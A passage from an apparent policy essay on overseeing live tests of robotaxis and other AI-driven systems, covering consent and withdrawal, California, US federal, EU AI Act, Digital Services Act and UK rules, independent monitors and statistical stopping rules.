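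Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn challenged this in *Critical Condition* (2020). Across six studies, people disliked a company's experiment no more than its worst policy, and they accepted experiments whose policies were all acceptable. Meyer's group responded with *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments they compare* (2020), in which the same 1,955 people rated both the policies and the experiment. Many still disapproved of the experiment after approving of each policy. Some people evidently object to randomisation itself, but this seems to depend on the case and on how researchers ask.

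Meyer's argument works well when a company would otherwise guess. Suppose a robotaxi company has 1,000 cars and two braking settings that seem equally safe. If it picks one setting for all the cars for a year, it has an even chance of picking the worse one, which gives an average of 500 car-years on the worse setting. If it instead tries each setting on 500 cars for a month and then adopts the better one, the cars spend about 42 car-years on the worse setting. Pedestrians are better off with the experiment, provided that a month is long enough to tell the settings apart.

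But this assumes that both settings are acceptable. A pedestrian who objects to driverless cars altogether will not care whether the company assigned the settings at random. The argument does not justify the Reddit experiment either, because the forum's members would not have accepted accounts posing as rape survivors as a permanent policy. Facebook's case is less clear because its users already had a ranked feed, but few would have agreed to one that hid their friends' good news.

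### Withdrawing from a street

A passenger who dislikes a robotaxi can get out and stop using the service, but a pedestrian can avoid robotaxis only by avoiding the streets they use, which may mean giving up a job or a route to school. Research participants are supposed to be able to withdraw without penalty, and pedestrians who must avoid those streets to withdraw do not have that right.

Mollen examines a similar problem in experimental houses, such as those at Delft University of Technology, where residents live with technology that researchers are testing. A resident who withdraws has to move out, and moving house in Britain cost about £7,000 on average in 2020. Even if a resident could stay and have the equipment switched off, the neighbours might still be part of the experiment. Street tests have the same difficulty, because a company cannot withdraw one pedestrian without withdrawing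 everyone nearby.

Withdrawing a person's data is hard too. A pedestrian might ask a company to delete every video in which she appears, but the company would probably have to search its recordings for her face to find them all, which is more surveillance than she had objected to. Deleting all footage of passers-by after a short time would protect her better, though the company would need to keep recordings of crashes and near misses for investigators.

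A group can withdraw more easily than an individual can. A company can program its cars to avoid a particular street, or to stay away from schools when children arrive and leave. But the cars may then drive through the next neighbourhood instead, and residents with time to organise are more likely to get an exemption. A city could limit this unfairness by setting the same rule for all schools rather than waiting for complaints.

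## Who supervises a live test and who can stop it

A city in California that wants robotaxis kept away from its schools can ask the companies or the state, but it cannot order this itself because state agencies issue the permits. In Texas, the Austin school district made such a request to Waymo, which kept driving. The table compares what five legal systems require a company to show before it exposes the public to a test, what it must report afterwards, and who can stop the test.

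| Legal system | Before exposure | During it | Who can halt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's robotaxi permits | Test miles and a written case that the car is safe | Crashes, mileage, stranded cars and system failures | The state's motor vehicle department, or its utilities commission for passenger service |
| US federal vehicle law | The maker's own certificate that the car meets federal standards | Crashes and safety defects | Usually the maker, though NHTSA can order a recall after investigating |
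| EU AI Act, for tests of high-risk systems | A test plan that an authority approves | Serious incidents | The national market surveillance authority |
| EU Digital Services Act, for the largest platforms | The platform's own risk assessment | Yearly risk assessments and audits | The European Commission |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act, for passenger pilots | A permit, with local consent for taxi-like services | Whatever the permit requires | The authority that issued the permit |

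### California's permits

In California, a company tests its cars first with a safety driver and then without one before deploying them outside a testing programme, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues a permit for each step. Ordinary cars must complete 50,000 miles in each testing phase, and heavy trucks 500,000, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

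Fifty thousand miles, which Waymo's whole fleet now covers in a little over two hours, is enough to identify a car that can barely drive but reveals little about injuries. Human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, by Waymo's benchmark. A robotaxi with ten times that rate would average about two in 50,000 miles, with a 15% chance of none.

A company therefore has to show that its system is safe mostly through a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the hardware, software and operations are safe. The California DMV may ask outside experts to review it. The deployment rules, in the DMV's *Order to Adopt*, require the department to be satisfied that the system poses no "unreasonable risk of accident, death, injury, or exacerbating injury". "Exacerbating injury" would cover the Cruise car's dragging of a woman it had already hit. The rules don't define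 "unreasonable" with a crash rate, so a company can't know exactly what it has to prove, and a critic can't easily show that the department made the wrong decision.

A company needs further approval, and usually 25,000 more test miles, for changes such as driving in a new area, on a new type of road, at different hours, or more than 15 miles per hour faster. Software updates and increases in fleet size do not by themselves require approval. The release that sent Waymo's cars past school buses would therefore not have needed approval as a software update. Nor would a company need approval to add cars faster than it adds remote assistants, which can leave a fleet stalled in a blackout. Approving every release would be impractical, but the department could ask for notice of releases that change how cars behave around people and cap the number of cars per assistant.

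To carry passengers, a company also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission. In August 2023 the commission let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours, although city officials objected that the cars were obstructing fire crews. Less than three months later, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit.

Two agencies can catch different problems, but only if the second makes its own judgement. In its January 2026 filing, Waymo argued that the commission's staff should normally be able to restore a suspended permit once the DMV has restored its own. That makes sense for a suspension over a faulty sensor, but less so when the commission has a separate concern, such as whether stranded passengers can reach anyone.

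The city has no veto, but before deployment a company must send local authorities a written notice with the roads it will use, the hours and a contact person. Since July 2026, local emergency officials have been able to close an area to robotaxis temporarily, and the company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes. It must also answer emergency crews' calls within 30 seconds, whereas one call during the San Francisco blackout took almost an hour to answer.

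### Reports and suspensions in California

The 2026 rules fill several gaps in the federal crash reports. Companies must give the DMV their mileage every quarter, so it can calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors too. They must also report stranded cars and system failures, and submit their federal crash reports in full, so Tesla could not hide from the DMV the crash descriptions it redacted for the public. The DMV can also ask which software version a car was running, so it could compare releases.

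Police can now issue a "notice of noncompliance" when a robotaxi breaks a traffic law. The company must send it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer considered the driving dangerous. These notices are valuable because they come from someone outside the company, but an officer has to be there to issue one.

One recording rule requires each car to store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, and the company must keep this data for three years. Cruise's car started dragging the woman nearly two seconds after the impact. The DMV can request later footage, but the required minimum would not have included the dragging, which was the part of the crash that mattered most to the DMV.

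The DMV must normally give 30 days' notice before it suspends or restricts a permit. It can act immediately if the cars pose an imminent hazard, if the company has misrepresented safety information, or if the driving system is under an open federal recall. The company can get a hearing within 21 days, but the order stays in force meanwhile. The DMV can also reduce the fleet, limit where and when it operates, or require a safety driver. These smaller measures may prove more useful than the power to suspend, because regulators whose only option is to ban a service will often do nothing.

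A regulator that waits for a recall can act too late. Waymo decided to file its school-bus recall only after it had finished correcting the fault.

### Recalls under US federal law

Federal law doesn't require a manufacturer to get a permit before it sells or operates a vehicle. The manufacturer certifies that the vehicle meets federal safety standards, which mostly concern equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, and NHTSA can check afterwards. Tesla certified its Cybercab this way, and NHTSA opened an audit of the certification the day the car entered commercial service. The agency wants to know how much Tesla relied on its own decision that some standards don't apply to a car without pedals or a steering wheel. It estimated that the audit covers 1,000 vehicles.

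If a manufacturer decides that its vehicles have a safety defect, it must fix them and tell NHTSA within five working days of that decision. A company that takes two months to decide is therefore not late. NHTSA can order a recall, but only after investigating and hearing the manufacturer's side, and the manufacturer can then challenge the order in court. That is why the agency's letters often consist of questions, as when it asked Waymo whether the company had stopped driving at school pick-up times.

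This system suits a faulty airbag, which stays the same until a mechanic replaces it, but robotaxi software may change again before an investigation finishes. A software recall can take only days, which is an advantage, but someone then has to check that the new version works. NHTSA opened its query into Waymo's school-bus correction almost a year after the company had installed it.

### Approved test plans under the EU AI Act

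The EU's AI Act requires approval of the test itself for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in recruitment, welfare or policing. Closed tests before launch are exempt, but tests in real-world conditions are not, according to the text published by the Emerging Technology Observatory.

The main conditions are in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 60*, a copy of the relevant article:

- The company submits a test plan to the national market surveillance authority. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law requires an explicit decision.
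- The company registers the test in an EU database.
- The test lasts no more than six months. The company can add six more by notifying the authority and explaining why.
- People taking part give informed consent and can withdraw without a reason.
- Someone can reverse or disregard whatever the system decides.

Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 61*, people must learn beforehand how long the test will last and how to ask for a decision to be reversed. Authorities can inspect without warning. After a serious incident, the company must reduce the danger immediately or suspend the test. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 76*, the authority can also suspend or end the test or demand changes, and it may act on an incident reported by anyone.

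Amsterdam's Smart Check shows how demanding these conditions could be. A similar pilot would probably now need applicants' consent, which would protect them but weaken the evidence, since people with something to hide are more likely to refuse. Reversibility is also difficult because, although an official can ignore a wrong flag, nobody can undo a home visit that has already happened.

Police can test without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible. Neither the test nor its outcome may harm the people involved, and the police must delete those people's data afterwards. Officers testing facial recognition without consent presumably could not stop a passer-by because of an alert, which would enforce the separation between research and policing that London's trials lacked. The Act's separate prohibitions, including its limits on live facial recognition, still apply. But these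 tests are recorded in a non-public part of the database, so the people scanned may never find out about them.

A newer provision covers robotaxis. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, let member states authorise real-world tests of high-risk AI in products such as cars, under a plan agreed with an authority. The provision omits the reversibility condition, which makes sense because a decision to brake can't be reversed. It still requires informed consent from the test's "subjects", whom the Act defines as people who participate. It is unclear whether pedestrians near a robotaxi count as participants. If they do, the company can't get their consent, and if they don't, the consent requirement doesn't protect them.

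The Omnibus also weakened the incentive to test by changing the timetable. The rules for real-world tests have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions*. But the safety requirements for recruitment, welfare and similar systems start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028. Until then, a company that simply launches a high-risk system seems to face fewer of the Act's conditions than one that tests it first. Most systems on the market by those dates will also stay exempt unless their design changes significantly, although public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030.

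A company that wants more help can apply to a regulatory sandbox, where it agrees a plan with the authority and receives guidance. If it follows both in good faith, it avoids administrative fines, but it is still liable for any damage. Every member state must have access to a working sandbox by 2 August 2027, a year later than the Act originally required. The Commission's detailed rules for sandboxes appeared only on 11 November 2026, according to Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026).

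Authorities may let a sandbox test run beyond the one-year limit, which is reasonable for a system whose effects appear slowly. They may also waive the condition that specifically protects participants who are vulnerable because of age or disability. The sandbox must still have appropriate safeguards, but it is hard to see why a closely supervised test should need that waiver.

### TikTok Lite and the Digital Services Act

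The Digital Services Act relies on the largest online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess the risks their own services create. A platform must do this once a year and before it introduces any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. It must then take reasonable steps to reduce them, but nobody has to approve the assessment before launch.

TikTok Lite was the first real test of this duty. In April 2024 TikTok launched the app in France and Spain with a rewards programme. Users earned points for watching videos, liking posts, following creators and inviting friends, and could exchange them for rewards such as shopping vouchers. The European Commission feared that the programme would make the app addictive, especially for children. TikTok replied that the rewards were only for adults and that it limited how much daily watching could earn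 points.

On 17 April the Commission asked TikTok for the risk assessment within 24 hours, and TikTok missed the deadline. On 22 April the Commission opened formal proceedings and threatened to suspend the rewards throughout the EU. TikTok suspended them itself two days later. In August it promised to withdraw the programme permanently and not replace it with an equivalent, and the Commission made the promise legally binding.

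The Commission's action against TikTok was extremely fast for platform regulation. It worked largely because the Commission could easily show that the document was missing and did not have to prove that anybody had become addicted. The drawback is that the case produced little evidence about whether the rewards were harmful and ended without a ruling that TikTok had broken the law.

The duty would be harder to enforce against a company that had written a plausible but mistaken assessment. Facebook could have written one for its 2018 ranking change and supported it with A/B tests. The company also makes the first decision about whether a feature is "critical", and a new weight in a ranking formula is less conspicuous than a points scheme and may look routine.

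### Britain's passenger pilots

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 gives local government more power than California does. A driverless taxi-like service needs a national permit and the consent of the local taxi licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London. London could therefore refuse a service that San Francisco would have to accept. In June 2025 the government brought forward small pilots of driverless taxi- and bus-like services to spring 2026, before the Act's full rules, planned for the second half of 2027.

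Under the full rules, self-driving cars must be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This standard is stricter than matching the average driver, but harder to measure. The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate the causes of incidents without assigning blame.

If local authorities can veto a test, a company might have to persuade dozens of them, some of which will want to protect existing taxi drivers. But a local authority is more likely to know where children cross and which streets ambulances use.

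### When the operator holds the evidence

All five systems depend heavily on information from the company they supervise. Cruise's briefings left out the dragging, Tesla redacted its crash accounts, and Waymo would not tell San Francisco's supervisors how long its cars had blocked traffic, according to the SFCTA. A regulator with full legal power to stop a test may have no reason to do so if the company's account is reassuring.

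Mandatory incident reports help, provided that somebody can check whether they are complete. Two independent lists make this possible. Suppose a company's log contains *a* traffic violations, police notices contain *b*, and *c* appear on both. Then

estimated total = *a* × *b* / *c*

If the company logs 120 violations, the police record 40, and 30 are on both lists, the estimated total is 160, so the company's log is missing about a quarter of them. The estimate is too low if blatant violations are more likely to appear on both lists, which seems probable. It would still show whether a company's records are reliable. California could now try this method with its police notices.

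Since October 2025, approved researchers have been able to apply under the Digital Services Act for non-public data from the largest platforms, which they can use to look for harms that incident forms don't cover. If a platform had kept a holdout like Twitter's, they could study it. But they can't make the platform create one or change anyone's feed, so only the company can run those experiments.

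An independent monitor examines the original records instead of relying on the company's summary. The Omnibus gives the EU's AI Office powers of this kind over AI systems in the largest platforms and many systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model. The office can order a company to open its systems to examination and preserve its data, and it can appoint outside experts. A monitor of a robotaxi fleet might watch recordings of 100 randomly chosen hours of driving each month. This would not find a one-in-a-million failure, but a company that left common failures out of its reports would risk being caught. Monitors who work with one company for years may grow sympathetic to it, so regulators should rotate them and pay them from a levy rather than let the company hire them.

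### Stopping rules

Even complete data may not lead to a decision without a stopping rule, set before the test, that specifies which results will end it. Medical trials often have such rules and an independent committee that sees the results as they come in.

For some severe failures, one case should be enough to halt testing. If a robotaxi drives on with a person underneath, similar cars should stay off the road until engineers know why. For less severe failures, the limit could be a small number of cases. Waymo could have agreed, for example, to avoid school-bus stops in any district with three violations until it had found and fixed the cause. The Austin district's count had reached 14 before Waymo began installing its correction. The rule would have worked only if someone had been checking the bus videos as the violations happened.

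Rates are harder, because a regulator who checks an ordinary 5% test every week will sooner or later get a false alarm. A running score avoids this. To detect a release that doubles Waymo's present rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, a monitor could calculate

score = 0.693 × injury crashes − 0.67 × million miles driven

Here 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2, used because the rule tests for a doubling of the injury crash rate, and 0.67 is the amount a doubling would add to that rate. The fleet goes back to the previous release if the score reaches 3. After ten million miles, a score of 3 would take 14 injury crashes, when about seven would be normal. If the release is no worse than the last one, the chance that the score ever reaches 3 is at most 5%, however often the monitor checks. If the release has doubled the injury crash rate, the score will reach 3 after about 13 million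 miles on average, or three to four weeks of Waymo's driving.

A rule for when to stop a test can't protect against rare deaths, and returning to old software may bring back an old fault. Whoever enforces the rule must also have nothing to gain from continuing the test. California's DMV could publish in advance which results would lead it to restrict a fleet. It could still make exceptions, but it would have to explain them.

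### The industry's case

Companies argue that slow approval causes deaths when the new system is safer than the old one. The argument is strong for Waymo, whose fleet has about 11 injury crashes a month. People driving the same miles at the benchmark rate would have about 64, so suspending the fleet for a month could cause some 50 extra injury crashes. The true number would be lower if some passengers took a bus or stayed at home, but a regulator who stops the whole fleet over a minor fault may well do more harm than good.

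California's utilities commission asked whether companies should have to attest again to 30 days of driving experience when they expand into new conditions, such as freeways. Waymo objected in its filing that the commission introduced this requirement for newcomers, whose cars had no record on the state's roads. The objection is fair when a company adds a few streets in the same city, but freeways are different. A car that stops in the wrong place is much more dangerous there, and the company's record on city streets can't show how often that will happen.

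The argument also holds only if the system's benefit is already known, which it seldom is when a company first applies. Cruise could have made the same claim in 2023, but its cars had driven too little to support it. For other systems, waiting does much less harm. It hurt nobody in Amsterdam, where caseworkers kept choosing whom to investigate, or on TikTok, where users went without vouchers.

When a fleet is as safe as Waymo's, it is usually best to restrict only the part that is failing. The Austin school district asked for Waymo's cars to stay off the city's roads for about eight hours each school day. A ban limited to streets with bus stops would have been even narrower and kept nearly all of the fleet's safety benefit while engineers looked for the fault.
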